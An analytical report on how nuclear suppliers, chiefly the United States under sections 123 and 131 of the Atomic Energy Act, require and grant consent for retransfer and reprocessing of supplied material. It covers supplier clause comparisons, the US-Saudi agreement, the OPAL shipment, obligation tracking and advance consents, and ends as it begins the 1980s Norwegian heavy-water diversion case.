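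It is hard to judge how well the retransfer rules work in practice. According to the May 2026 account, suppliers have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. This suggests that members do not use the guidelines to obstruct ordinary trade. But the group is describing its own record, and the account concerns applications for export licences. It does not show how often recipients asked the original supplier for consent to a retransfer, or how often they shipped without asking.

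## Consent clauses in bilateral nuclear agreements

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines often give A no veto over ordinary reactor fuel, so A must negotiate for one if it wants it. Governments usually do this in a nuclear cooperation agreement, which sets the terms for later sales between two countries. Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act specifies what U.S. agreements, called "123 agreements," must contain, so the matter is not left to negotiators. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counted 26 in place.

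### What section 123a requires

Section 123a, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements for an agreement. Some match the supplier guidelines, such as full-scope safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states. Under three others, B needs US consent before it acts:

- Paragraph 5 covers retransfers. B must guarantee that supplied nuclear material and facilities, and any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with them, will not leave its jurisdiction without US consent. The guarantee also covers classified nuclear data.
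- Paragraph 7 covers reprocessing and enrichment. B also needs approval to alter plutonium, irradiated material or uranium enriched above 20 per cent in any other way.
- Paragraph 8 covers storage. The United States must approve in advance any facility where B stores separated plutonium or uranium enriched above 20 per cent.

The rules on reprocessing and storage apply even if nothing leaves B. They still matter for onward transfers, because separated plutonium is easier to ship than spent fuel. The retransfer rule has no exception for nuclear-weapon states, so a civil agreement with China must contain it too.

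The United States must also have a right to demand the return of what it supplied, and of nuclear material produced with it, if B explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. An unauthorised retransfer alone does not trigger this right, so if B ships US fuel to C but keeps its safeguards agreement, the law gives the United States no automatic claim to get the fuel back. Negotiators could add such a claim, but B might be unable to honour it once the fuel was in C, and C may have made no commitment to the United States.

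An agreement should also specify that the consent right continues after the agreement ends. Section 123a expressly requires this of the safeguards guarantee, for as long as the supplied items remain under B's control, but its paragraph on retransfers has no such wording. Spent fuel remains a concern long after a 30-year agreement has ended.

US law repeats the retransfer condition at the licensing stage. Each export needs its own authorisation, and one of the licensing criteria is that the recipient may not retransfer the exports without prior US approval (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2025). The criteria explicitly cover sensitive nuclear technology, which paragraph 5 does not mention.

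The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements if including it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Kerr and Nikitin found that no agreement in force as of January 2025 had such an exemption, although a separate 2006 law had waived some requirements for India.

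### Plutonium that the supplier never shipped

The supplier guidelines leave a recipient some room to argue that it can sell plutonium separated from supplied fuel without the supplier's consent, because the supplier never provided any plutonium. Section 123a rules out this argument by covering material produced "through the use of" supplied facilities or material.

A tonne of spent fuel from a typical power reactor contains about 10 kilograms of plutonium, or roughly 1 per cent. The IAEA counts that plutonium as 10 effective kilograms, compared with 1.6 for a tonne of fresh fuel enriched to 4 per cent.

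The clause can require US consent for transfers of fuel that another country supplied. Suppose a US company sells B a reactor, and B buys the fuel from D. B can sell surplus fresh fuel to C without US consent, subject to any terms D has set. Once B has used the fuel, it contains plutonium produced in a US-supplied reactor, so B needs US consent to send it to C.

US retransfer consent covers the plutonium in D's spent fuel but not the uranium. However, B cannot ship the two separately without reprocessing the fuel, which also requires US approval. The reprocessing rule is broader than the retransfer rule because it covers material "used in" a supplied reactor as well as material produced there. If D has a similar clause, B needs both governments' consent.

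Each agreement's definitions determine how much US hardware a reactor must contain before US conditions apply to its plutonium. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) quotes the retransfer clause of the US-Japan agreement signed in 1987. The clause covers both "equipment", which includes complete reactors and some other listed items, and "components", but its rule on produced material applies only to supplied material and equipment. If a company sells another country a whole reactor, the United States therefore gets a say over the plutonium. If the company sells only a part that counts as a component, the United States can control the resale of that part but not the plutonium. The definition of equipment varies between 123 agreements, so selling the same part could give the United States a say over plutonium in one country but not in another.

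The case is harder if B separates plutonium from US fuel, makes new fuel from it and burns that fuel in its own reactor, which yields more plutonium. B made the new fuel itself, but the United States could argue that B was still using the original material indirectly. A drafter can avoid the dispute by explicitly extending the clause to every later generation of produced material.

To apply these rules, A and B must track whose fuel or reactor the plutonium came from, because the IAEA's inventories do not record this. Specialists call material "obligated" if a particular supplier's conditions follow it wherever it goes.

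### How five suppliers write the clause

Glasgow and colleagues at the law firm Pillsbury compared five suppliers' agreements in a study for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry. They assessed whether US export controls put American companies at a disadvantage, so the institute had an interest in showing that US terms are unusually strict. The table summarises the clauses they quote, all from agreements signed between 1987 and 2012.

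| Supplier | Agreements with | Retransfers that need the supplier's consent | Reprocessing consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | Nuclear and other materials, equipment and components; material produced with supplied material or equipment | Yes |
| Japan | Kazakhstan, Russia, South Korea, Jordan | Nuclear and other materials, equipment and technology; equipment based on that technology; nuclear material recovered or produced as a by-product | In most agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, but not with Kazakhstan |
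| Japan | Euratom | Nuclear material, but only if the required assurances are missing | The study quotes no clause |
| South Korea | UAE, Argentina, Japan | Nuclear and other materials, equipment and technology; material produced with supplied material or equipment | With the UAE, but not with Argentina |
| France | UAE, Brazil | Facilities, equipment and technology; facilities and equipment derived from them | No |
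| Russia | Brazil | Uranium enriched above 20 per cent, plutonium and heavy water | No |

The differences are clearest for ordinary fuel. If B wants to send C fresh fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, it needs consent under the US and South Korean clauses and under most Japanese ones. Under Russia's agreement with Brazil, B only has to meet conditions on peaceful use, safeguards and physical protection. The French clause in the study does not mention fuel. But some French agreements require consent for spent fuel from a reactor that France supplied or that has major French components, even if another country supplied the fuel.

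The Russian clause requires written consent to re-export "plutonium", but the words that Glasgow and colleagues quote don't make clear whether this includes plutonium still inside spent fuel. B might argue that it covers only separated plutonium. A clause that names plutonium should specify whether it includes plutonium in spent fuel, because most of the plutonium in a country without a reprocessing plant will be in that form.

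Glasgow and colleagues describe Russia as the only one of the five suppliers that applies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's less restrictive rule on retransfers. Their summary of that rule mentions assurances but omits the cases in which the guidelines require consent, which makes US terms look further from the common standard than they are. The three materials in the Russian clause are essentially the ones for which the guidelines require consent. The United States goes beyond the guidelines mainly on ordinary fuel and on reactors and their parts. Russia's clause may fall short of the guidelines because it does not mention enrichment or reprocessing equipment, although such exports may never have been expected under the agreement with Brazil.

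The comparison also suggests that American terms are not uniquely strict. Japan and South Korea claim much the same rights as the United States, which the paper acknowledges even though it weakens the case of the client it was written for. The Japanese, South Korean and French clauses cover technology, which the US-Japan clause does not list. The United States fills that gap outside the agreement by regularly asking recipient governments to promise not to retransfer technology without its approval.

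Japan's agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is a compromise between requiring assurances and requiring consent. Euratom can pass Japanese nuclear material to a third country if it has assurances of peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection and equivalent promises about later transfers. It needs Japan's written consent only if those assurances are missing. Japan therefore keeps a veto over unusual transfers without making a trusted partner ask about routine ones. The clause appears to require the third country to give its assurances to the "receiving Party", which is Euratom. If so, Japan would depend on Euratom to enforce promises that the third country never made to Japan.

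Many of the clauses permit a retransfer only "if the parties agree" or forbid it "unless" they do, which has the same effect as requiring prior consent. The wording sounds more equal than a request for permission, and it usually applies in both directions. Japan, for example, has the same right over anything it supplies to the United States.

A supplier country can also require consent for re-exports through its export licences. Japan's trade ministry may ask for a certificate in which the user promises not to re-export goods without the original exporter's written consent. This lets the exporting company refuse a resale, and it may decide based on its own commercial interests. A government that wants the decision to be based on security should also require its own consent.

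The study reflects the law as of mid-2011, and some of the agreements it lists have since changed. When the study appeared, a 1972 agreement still governed US cooperation with South Korea. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the current agreement allows South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission agrees. Anyone relying on a row of the table should therefore check the current text. The newest US example is the agreement with Saudi Arabia.

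### The US-Saudi agreement

The US energy secretary signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister signed it on 22 July. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. It would last 30 years and allow the United States to supply reactors, equipment and low-enriched fuel. According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the agreement bars retransfer without US consent and requires approval before Saudi Arabia reprocesses spent fuel or alters sensitive material. FDD, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to oppose the agreement, so it had no reason to exaggerate these protections.

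The agreement keeps the consent requirement for enrichment but describes how the United States might give consent. Uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched "if the parties agree in writing", after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a further study. Menton notes that all 123 agreements require consent for such activities but do not usually spell out these possibilities.

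The United States can still legally refuse, and Menton found nothing in the text that obliges it to supply enrichment technology, but refusal may become politically harder. If the study supports enrichment, Saudi Arabia can argue that it has completed the steps in the agreement. A supplier that wants to set out steps toward consent without weakening its veto should state that completing them creates no duty to agree. Two letters accompanying the agreement remain classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments have already reached a further understanding.

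The consent right also depends on how much Saudi Arabia buys from the United States. Under such a clause, Saudi Arabia would not need US consent for an enrichment plant built without US technology and fed with uranium that has no US connection. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. If those suppliers are mostly American, more of the Saudi programme will come under US consent rights. But the two governments can agree to qualify other companies, including foreign ones.

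Saudi Arabia's weak export controls have received less attention, though they bear more directly on retransfer. According to the US government's own assessment of the agreement, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the country "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Without such rules, the Saudi government may struggle to keep its promise on retransfers, and the supplier guidelines advise members to consider restraint in cases like this.

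An accompanying safeguards agreement should make an improper export easier to notice. Saudi Arabia would have to tell the IAEA what nuclear imports it has received from the United States, where they are, and which covered materials it has exported, and update this information yearly. These reports would be more specific to the supplier than ordinary IAEA accounts. But a yearly update could arrive months after a shipment, and the agreement's confidentiality terms would determine whether the IAEA could share the information with the United States.

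The agreement was not in force as of 3 December 2026, when an analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute expected it to take effect later that month (AGSI, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 15 October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey had introduced a resolution to block it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported on 1 December that the two senators expected a vote late that week or early the next. No result had been reported as of 5 December.

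To stop the agreement, both the Senate and the House would have to pass the resolution, and each would need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. Congress's role here resembles notice with objection, because the agreement can take effect if Congress does not object within 90 days of "continuous session," a count that excludes some longer recesses. If the President had exempted the agreement from one of the nine requirements, it would have needed Congress's approval to take effect.

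After the bilateral agreement enters into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors must still approve the accompanying safeguards agreement before deliveries can start, and each US export would need authorisation. The retransfer clause may not matter much for years after that, because Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet and so no spent fuel to send abroad.

### Why recipients resist

Spent fuel is also the main reason buyers dislike consent clauses. Glasgow and colleagues note that countries starting a nuclear power programme typically don't want to build expensive facilities for long-term storage or disposal of spent fuel, so they will probably need to send it abroad for storage, reprocessing or disposal. If A supplied the reactor or the fuel, they need A's consent to do this, and many buyers consider this critically important when they choose a supplier.

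The buyer also has to commit long before it knows how A will decide. It signs the agreement before the reactor exists, then runs the reactor for decades and lets the spent fuel cool for years before shipping it. By then A may have a different government or a quarrel with C. None of the consent clauses in the study sets a deadline for A's answer or limits the grounds for refusal. Glasgow and colleagues point out that a consent right lets the supplier deny or delay approval as it sees fit, whereas assurances on safeguards and peaceful use are standard and uncontroversial.

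Control over reprocessing may be even harder to accept, because it limits what B can do with its own spent fuel on its own territory. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have nevertheless accepted terms stricter than a consent rule, promising the United States that they will not enrich or reprocess at all. The Emirates' agreement permits revision if a neighbour obtains more permissive terms from the United States. A concession to one buyer can therefore allow another to renegotiate, which gives the United States a reason to resist exceptions.

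Buyers can reduce these risks without rejecting consent altogether. They can ask for assurances to replace consent in routine cases, as Euratom did with Japan, or for advance consent to activities they already plan. The United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel for its civil power programme. Buyers can also look for a supplier with lighter terms. Menton writes that rival suppliers have historically not asked for the same assurances as the United States. The five-supplier comparison suggests this is truer of Russia than of Japan or South Korea.

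### Why suppliers insist

In testimony to a US House committee, Squassoni (2018) described nuclear cooperation as a trade-off between the benefits of selling material, equipment and services and the risks of proliferation. In this view, the requirements of section 123 minimise the risk that a buyer will misuse American supplies. Unlike the other requirements, consent to retransfer lets the United States judge the third country as well as the buyer.

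The long delay that worries B is also A's best argument for a consent right. When A sells a reactor, it can't know which country will want the spent fuel 30 years later or what that country's government will be like. Passed-on assurances fix the conditions at the time of sale, while a consent right lets A consider what it has learned since, for instance that C's leaders have begun to talk openly about building a bomb.

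The value of this veto depends on the material. For fresh fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, it adds relatively little if C has full-scope safeguards, and B has to request consent for every shipment. A veto is worth more for separated plutonium, which C could turn into a weapon much faster, perhaps before other governments had time to respond to a warning from inspectors. Spent fuel falls in between, because C would first have to reprocess it.

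A supplier could require consent for transfers of spent fuel and plutonium but accept assurances for fresh fuel. This would protect the supplier against the most dangerous transfers, but it would not satisfy a buyer whose main worry is where to send its spent fuel. The supplier could help that buyer by setting a deadline for its own decision, limiting the grounds for refusal to a short list, or consenting in advance to transfers to named countries.

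## How a retransfer is approved, singly or in advance

A consent clause gives A the right to decide about a retransfer, but in the United States, section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act determines which officials decide and what they must consider. The law calls each approval a "subsequent arrangement" because it comes after the cooperation agreement that made it necessary. Some approvals cover a single shipment, while others cover everything a partner may want to reprocess for 30 years. Critics doubt that the law allows the broader approvals.

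### From request to approval

The recipient must request approval for a retransfer. Before 1978 it did this using a form known as MB 10. US officials granted such requests "almost as a matter of course", according to a 1979 law journal note quoted in Greenberg (2019), *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*. Congress added section 131 in 1978 to make officials examine the requests properly.

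Under the current text of *Subsequent arrangements* in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy decides whether to approve a retransfer but needs the agreement of the Secretary of State. The State Department also leads any policy negotiations about retransfers. The Secretary of Energy must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but neither has a veto.

Every approval needs a written finding that it "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The Energy Department publishes this finding, with a notice of the proposed approval, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The approval can take effect no sooner than 15 days later. Outsiders can object during that time, but section 131 gives them no right to stop the shipment.

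If any of the four agencies believes that an approval might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department must write an unclassified assessment of the safeguards and peaceful-use promises involved. This assessment was optional until 1998. The State Department has 60 days to write it, unless the President waives the limit, and the Energy Department cannot go ahead in the meantime. A single agency can therefore delay an approval by about two months, even if it cannot prevent it.

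Section 131 also required the Energy Department to set deadlines for the other agencies' views, name the officials responsible for meeting them and identify controversial requests early. Applicants should learn at the start, as far as practicable, what information every agency will want. These are sensible rules for any consent system, but they set no deadline for the final answer, and B is not allowed to ship until the two departments agree. For requests to reprocess, the law requires only "timely consideration".

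### Why reprocessing goes to Congress

If B wants to send US-obligated spent fuel to C for reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must also send the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate a report giving the reasons for approval. The approval then has to wait for 15 days of continuous session, or 15 calendar days in an emergency. The same rule applies to reprocessing in B itself, and to any later retransfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. Congress does not vote on the approval. It could pass a law to block it, but 15 days is very little time for that, so in practice Congress is only notified.

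In two cases, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also find that the reprocessing or retransfer will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The first is reprocessing at a plant that, before 10 March 1978, had neither reprocessed power-reactor fuel nor been the subject of an approval. The second is the retransfer to a non-nuclear-weapon state of more than 500 grams of plutonium separated in such a plant. For older plants and the plutonium they separate, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

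In making the finding, officials must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before a state could turn the diverted material into a bomb. Greenberg distinguishes this from the IAEA's goal of timely detection, which is to discover a diversion within the time a state needs to convert the material. Detection on the last day would meet that goal but leave other governments no time to act. This helps explain why the law singles out reprocessing, which shortens the time between a diversion and a bomb.

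Natural uranium gets the simplest treatment because US law classes it as "source material", and the extra rules apply only to "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

| What B wants to send to C | Findings the law requires | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Defence and security | No |
| Spent fuel for examination | Defence and security | No |
| Spent fuel for reprocessing | Defence and security; also proliferation risk if the plant counts as new | Yes |
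| More than 500 g of plutonium from reprocessing, to a non-nuclear-weapon state | Defence and security; also proliferation risk if the plant that separated it counts as new | Yes |

The Department of Energy's *Office of Arms Control and Nonproliferation; Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006) is an example of the simpler procedure for spent fuel. Five irradiated fuel rods, containing 7,448 grams of uranium and 85 grams of plutonium, were to go from Sweden to a Norwegian research institute, which would examine them with neutrons and send them back. Because no one was going to reprocess the rods, the notice contains only the finding on defence and security, and it mentions no wait beyond the 15 days after publication.

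Congress has more power when a foreign country wants to send spent power-reactor fuel to the United States for storage. A US commitment to accept the fuel must normally be before Congress for 60 days of continuous session, and section 131 lets Congress reject it by resolution. Kerr and Nikitin note that a 1983 Supreme Court decision casts doubt on such resolutions, which do not go to the President for signature. The rule reflects domestic concerns more than proliferation concerns, since spent fuel stored in the United States is far from any foreign bomb programme.

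### The OPAL shipment

OPAL is a research reactor at Lucas Heights, near Sydney, that produces medical isotopes. *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025), a notice from the US National Nuclear Security Administration published on 8 May 2025, covers sending 186 of the reactor's spent fuel assemblies to the French company Orano for reprocessing at La Hague. The agency is part of the Energy Department, and its acting head signed the notice on the Secretary's behalf.

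The assemblies contained 425,145.70 grams of low-enriched uranium, of which 47,711.91 grams, or 11.22 per cent, was uranium-235. They also contained 4,000.63 grams of plutonium. In effective kilograms, the unit the IAEA uses, the uranium comes to about 5.4 (425.1 × 0.1122²) and the plutonium to 4.0, although the uranium weighs about a hundred times as much. Australia would therefore also have had to notify the IAEA in advance, a separate duty from asking for US consent.

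The US-Australian agreement governed the fuel before the shipment, and the US-Euratom agreement would govern it afterwards. The notice contains both the finding on defence and security and the finding on proliferation risk. The second may not have been compulsory, because La Hague began reprocessing in the 1960s, although it has added new plants since 1978.

The approval could take effect no sooner than 23 May, 15 days after publication, and only once 15 days of continuous session had passed since the report to Congress. The two periods could run at the same time, so the whole wait might have been little more than two weeks. Sending the report a month after publication would have delayed the approval by about a month.

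ANSTO, the Australian agency that runs the reactor, had planned a shipment to France for 2025, its first there since 2018. According to ANSTO's *Safe export of spent fuel*, OPAL fuel left Lucas Heights for a port in New South Wales on 3–4 September. This was almost certainly the fuel described in the notice. If so, it left more than three months after the earliest date for approval, and the US waiting periods probably did not determine when the ship sailed. But the notice does not give the date of Australia's request, so outsiders cannot tell how long US officials took to publish the notice.

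The notice also describes what will happen to the contents. Orano will own any uranium and plutonium it recovers. The plutonium is either to go into mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium, for civil power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or to be disposed of on terms acceptable to the United States. A drafter could also specify the permitted uses, because a consent that names only the destination leaves C free to choose a use that A would have refused.

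Kerr and Nikitin explain that before the Energy Department approves a transfer of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, it must consult the Secretary of Defense on whether the material will be adequately protected against theft and sabotage during transport. The OPAL fuel contained twice that amount of plutonium, though none of it had been separated.

### Keeping track of obligated material

The notice gives the amount of US-obligated material in the OPAL fuel to a hundredth of a gram. That figure comes from bookkeeping, because atoms, unlike chips, have no serial numbers, and nobody can tell which governments' conditions apply to a fuel assembly by examining it.

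The World Nuclear Association's industry report *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015) compares obligations to flags on the material. A batch can collect several flags as it moves from country to country. If a Japanese power company buys uranium from an Australian mine and has it enriched in the United States, the fuel carries both Australian and American flags, and so does the plutonium that forms in it. To send the spent fuel to France, the company needs consent from both governments, unless they have given it in advance.

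Processing plants mix uranium from many owners, so accountants track the flags using two rules, which the Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* explains. Under equivalence, a customer who delivers Australian-obligated uranium to a plant gets back an equivalent amount of product with the Australian flag, whichever atoms it contains. Under proportionality, if 60 per cent of the uranium in a mixture is Australian-obligated, so is 60 per cent of the material produced from it, including any plutonium made in a reactor.

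Equivalence does not allow an owner to move the flag from enriched uranium to natural uranium, because the supplier's conditions would then apply to less sensitive material.

Owners can also trade flags without moving any material. A company might do this to avoid shipping uranium across an ocean, or because a reprocessing plant wants fuel with only one set of obligations. *Nuclear Material* (2016), a US Government Accountability Office study, counted 817 such swaps between US facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. According to a Department of Energy presentation, the materials on both sides of a swap must match in quantity, chemical form and isotopic composition.

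Swaps across borders could defeat a consent right. Suppose B holds fuel with A's flag and wants to sell it to C, which A distrusts. If B could exchange flags with an owner in a fourth country, it could send its fuel to C without asking A. A's conditions would then apply to an equal amount of fuel in the fourth country, but C would have the fuel B wanted to sell. Suppliers therefore treat an international swap much like a retransfer. The World Nuclear Association reports that an international swap needs consent from the authorities in both places and from every country whose flag is involved. Such swaps are very rare, but the United States, Canada and Australia have permitted swaps within the United States and within the European Union.

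Even domestic swaps have put the United States at risk of breaking its promises to foreign suppliers. GAO found that some US facilities had traded away more of a material than they held and had carried negative balances for extended periods. The government has since introduced a report on each facility's balance, and the national database does not close a facility's accounts for a period until its foreign obligations balance.

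### What the United States knows about its material abroad

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that US agencies could not fully account for US nuclear material overseas. Most agreements entitled the United States to ask its partners for inventories, but the agencies had not done so systematically. Their database recorded exports well but could not show the material's current location, or whether it had since been burned in a reactor or reprocessed. The IAEA's accounts could not supply the missing information because they do not track obligations to supplier countries.

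The study's best-known figure comes from a 1992 request by Congress for the location of all the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. The agencies confirmed the whereabouts of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or about 7 per cent. The rest was not necessarily missing, as the agencies had only 90 days to respond. Of the 36 estimates they sent to partners for checking, 22 matched, 6 did not and 8 got no reply in time. GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the work in the next 18 years.

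By 2011 the United States compared its accounts every year with only five partners, and plant by plant with only one. Japan's annual report was 69 pages long. Euratom's was one page with a single total for all 27 member states, so US officials could not have identified which countries or plants in Europe held US-obligated plutonium.

The agencies mostly rejected the recommendation to compare accounts with every partner, calling it unnecessary. They also objected on practical grounds, because the agreements are reciprocal. If the United States asked Australia for a plant-by-plant account, it would have to report on hundreds of its own sites that held Australian material, while Australia would report on only a few. Australia nevertheless compares accounts with all its partners each year and reports the results to its parliament. It has a stronger reason to do so, since it exports a great deal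 of uranium and has no nuclear power plants of its own.

Tracking improved somewhat after 2011. GAO records that the Energy Department published an initial inventory of US-origin highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013. By June 2017 the department had begun to reconcile its records of plutonium overseas, which it expected to take years. But as of September 2016 the agencies had not set up a central register of US material abroad. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) repeats the 2011 study's warning that, without an accurate inventory, the United States may not know whether its partners are sending the notifications it needs to exercise its rights. If B ships obligated plutonium without asking, A may have no record that would reveal it.

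Other suppliers consider tracking important enough to delay trade for it. Australia and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2014 but still needed an administrative arrangement, which CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, describes as the practical procedures for tracking, accounting for and reporting on Australian uranium. *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two governments did not announce the arrangement until 9 July 2026, after two years of talks. India accepts IAEA inspection only at certain civil facilities, so Australia relies more heavily on this accounting than it would in a country with full-scope safeguards. Neither government has published how it will work.

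### Advance consent

The Carter administration reviewed each reprocessing request separately. The first approval under section 131 followed Japan's request in August 1978 to send spent fuel to Britain, and similar approvals for Japan continued for a decade. In 1981 President Reagan announced that the United States would not hinder civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. His administration then began to give consent for many years at a time.

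| Partner | What the United States approved | Where | What control it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Norway, 1984 | Sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing | La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain | Separate consent for the return of plutonium; a right to end the consent in exceptional circumstances |
| Japan, 1988 | Reprocessing, use of the plutonium, and sending spent fuel to Europe | Japanese plants, including some not yet built, and Europe | A right to suspend in extreme circumstances |
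| Euratom, 1996 | Reprocessing and other fuel-cycle activities | Any Euratom plant that Euratom designates | Consent for at least some transfers out of Euratom |
| India, 2010 | Reprocessing | Two new Indian plants under IAEA safeguards | A new arrangement for each further plant; access to check physical protection |

The Swedish and Norwegian consents were narrow. They covered shipments to two named plants, both in nuclear-weapon states, and the United States still had to agree before any separated plutonium came back. But it gave up case-by-case review of those shipments for 30 years.

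The consent given to Japan went much further, because it allowed reprocessing in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cooperation agreement contains the consent rights that section 123a requires, and consent is granted in a separate "implementing agreement" for as long as the cooperation agreement lasts. The original 30-year term ended in July 2018, but the agreement remains in force until one side ends it. Japan needed another approval, also for 30 years, to bring plutonium home by sea after European plants had separated it. A drafter who wants advance consent to cover a whole chain of transfers therefore has to include the return of the material.

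The Euratom agreement authorises reprocessing directly, at any plant Euratom designates. Its first term ended in April 2026, after which it renews automatically for five years at a time. The agreement's broad consent appears to cover what happens inside Euratom, so shipments to other countries can still need approval. For example, when five fuel rods left Euratom in 2006, going from Sweden to Norway, the United States published a subsequent arrangement for them. Greenberg's claim that the agreement contains no consent rights at all therefore seems too strong.

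India's arrangement works plant by plant. The 2008 cooperation agreement gave India consent to reprocess, provided it first built a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed in July 2010 set out procedures for two such plants. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to block the arrangement by joint resolution but did not. If India wants to reprocess fuel from US-supplied reactors at a third plant, the two governments need a new arrangement, which must also go to Congress.

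A normally learns about a shipment when B requests consent. If A consents in advance, B makes no request, so A needs another source of information. The amount of information can vary widely between partners with similar freedom to reprocess, as Japan's 69 pages and Euratom's single page show. A clause that gives consent in advance should require B to report each shipment, or at least to send yearly accounts for each plant.

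The right to suspend consent also varies in strength. Under the Japanese agreement, a decision to suspend would "only be taken in the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern". The decision would have to come from the highest levels of government, and the suspension would have to be as limited and short as possible. A US official with serious but unproven suspicions could hardly meet that standard. The clauses for Sweden and Norway required only "exceptional circumstances of concern", which makes it easier for a supplier to act on a warning.

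### Did Congress allow it?

Greenberg argues that Congress wanted the United States to keep its consent rights and use them when requests arrived. Section 123a requires a partner to promise to seek approval. Greenberg reasons that this promise achieves nothing if the agreement itself can grant that approval for as long as it lasts.

Section 131 provides a stronger argument because, before certain approvals, officials must find that the risk of proliferation will not rise significantly above the level "which exists at the time that approval is requested". They can judge this for a shipment next month, but it is much harder to see how they could do so for plutonium that a plant will separate in 25 years, perhaps under a different government. Timely warning depends on similar facts, such as how quickly a country could build a bomb and how good the inspections are. In 1988 the congressional auditors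 concluded that the consent for Japan did not meet the timely-warning standard, although they did not rule out every long-term consent.

The executive branch interpreted that standard more broadly. Its assessment of Japan included political and trade indicators as well as technical ones, so a country's good record could make up for a short technical warning time. Greenberg objects that officials already consider such factors when they judge the overall proliferation risk. If timely warning included the same factors, Congress had no reason to name it separately and put it first.

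The text also gives the government's position some support. Section 131 directs officials to try to speed up reprocessing requests when a cooperation agreement already contains the "terms and conditions" for reprocessing. Congress therefore expected some agreements to settle reprocessing questions in advance. But the provision is still written for a partner that sends a request and officials who consider it, which fits a fast-track procedure better than a 30-year approval.

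Greenberg claims that consent in the agreement makes the guarantee empty, but how accurate this is depends on how the consent is written. It is fairly accurate for the Euratom agreement, because Euratom can choose its own plants, and less accurate for Sweden and Norway. The guarantee still restricted those two countries, which could use two named plants without asking but needed approval to send fuel anywhere else.

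Congress also had chances to object to the Japanese agreement. The Defense Department and the NRC both opposed it, and the Senate debated whether it was lawful, but a resolution to block it failed by 53 votes to 30. Members of Congress who dislike advance consent can object that they got one vote on 30 years of reprocessing, while section 131 would have given them a report on every approval. But Congress has longer to review a cooperation agreement than the 15 days under section 131, and the review comes with a procedure for a vote.

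The courts have not settled whether the consents are legal. Opponents sued over the Swedish and Norwegian agreements, but in 1985 a federal court dismissed the case as a political question without ruling on the issue. Greenberg concedes that the policy is probably safe from challenge, partly because judges defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws and partly because Congress has accepted the practice for so long. The argument from deference is weaker now because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision Greenberg cites for it, in 2024. Congress's long acceptance still supports the policy, and another court might also refuse to hear the case.

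The practical argument for advance consent is that recipients need to plan, especially for a reprocessing plant, which takes years to build and needs a steady supply of fuel for decades. The World Nuclear Association complains that "cumbersome and unpredictable consent procedures" prevent useful swaps of obligations. Much less is at stake in swaps than in reprocessing, but the owner of a reprocessing plant has even more reason to want a predictable answer.

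Advance consent lets B plan ahead but reduces A's flexibility, and A loses more flexibility the longer the consent lasts. Greenberg cites no case in which a partner misused an advance consent. The objection is that the United States has little control left if circumstances change, which would apply even to partners with perfect records. India's arrangement limits this loss better than Euratom's because India can plan around the two plants it has agreed on with the United States, and the United States can reconsider before India adds another.

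## When consent is ignored, refused or delayed

A consent clause is a promise by the recipient, and the supplier may not learn for years that it was broken. This happened to Norway with heavy water in the 1980s. Norway sold one consignment to a West German company and another to Romania, and both apparently ended up in India. India had not joined the NPT and wanted heavy water for reactors that were not under international inspection. It denied receiving either consignment.

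### The flight from Oslo

In 1983 the German company Rohstoff Einfuhr, owned by the broker Alfred Hempel, bought 15.18 tonnes of heavy water from the Norwegian producer Norsk Hydro. The German company had usually bought a tonne or two a year. *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (Milhollin 1988) gives the most detailed account of what followed and argues that Germany should have investigated. Some of its details rest on intelligence and press reports, but Time's *A Case of Hot Water* reports that the Norwegian Foreign Ministry confirmed that some 15 tonnes had gone astray.

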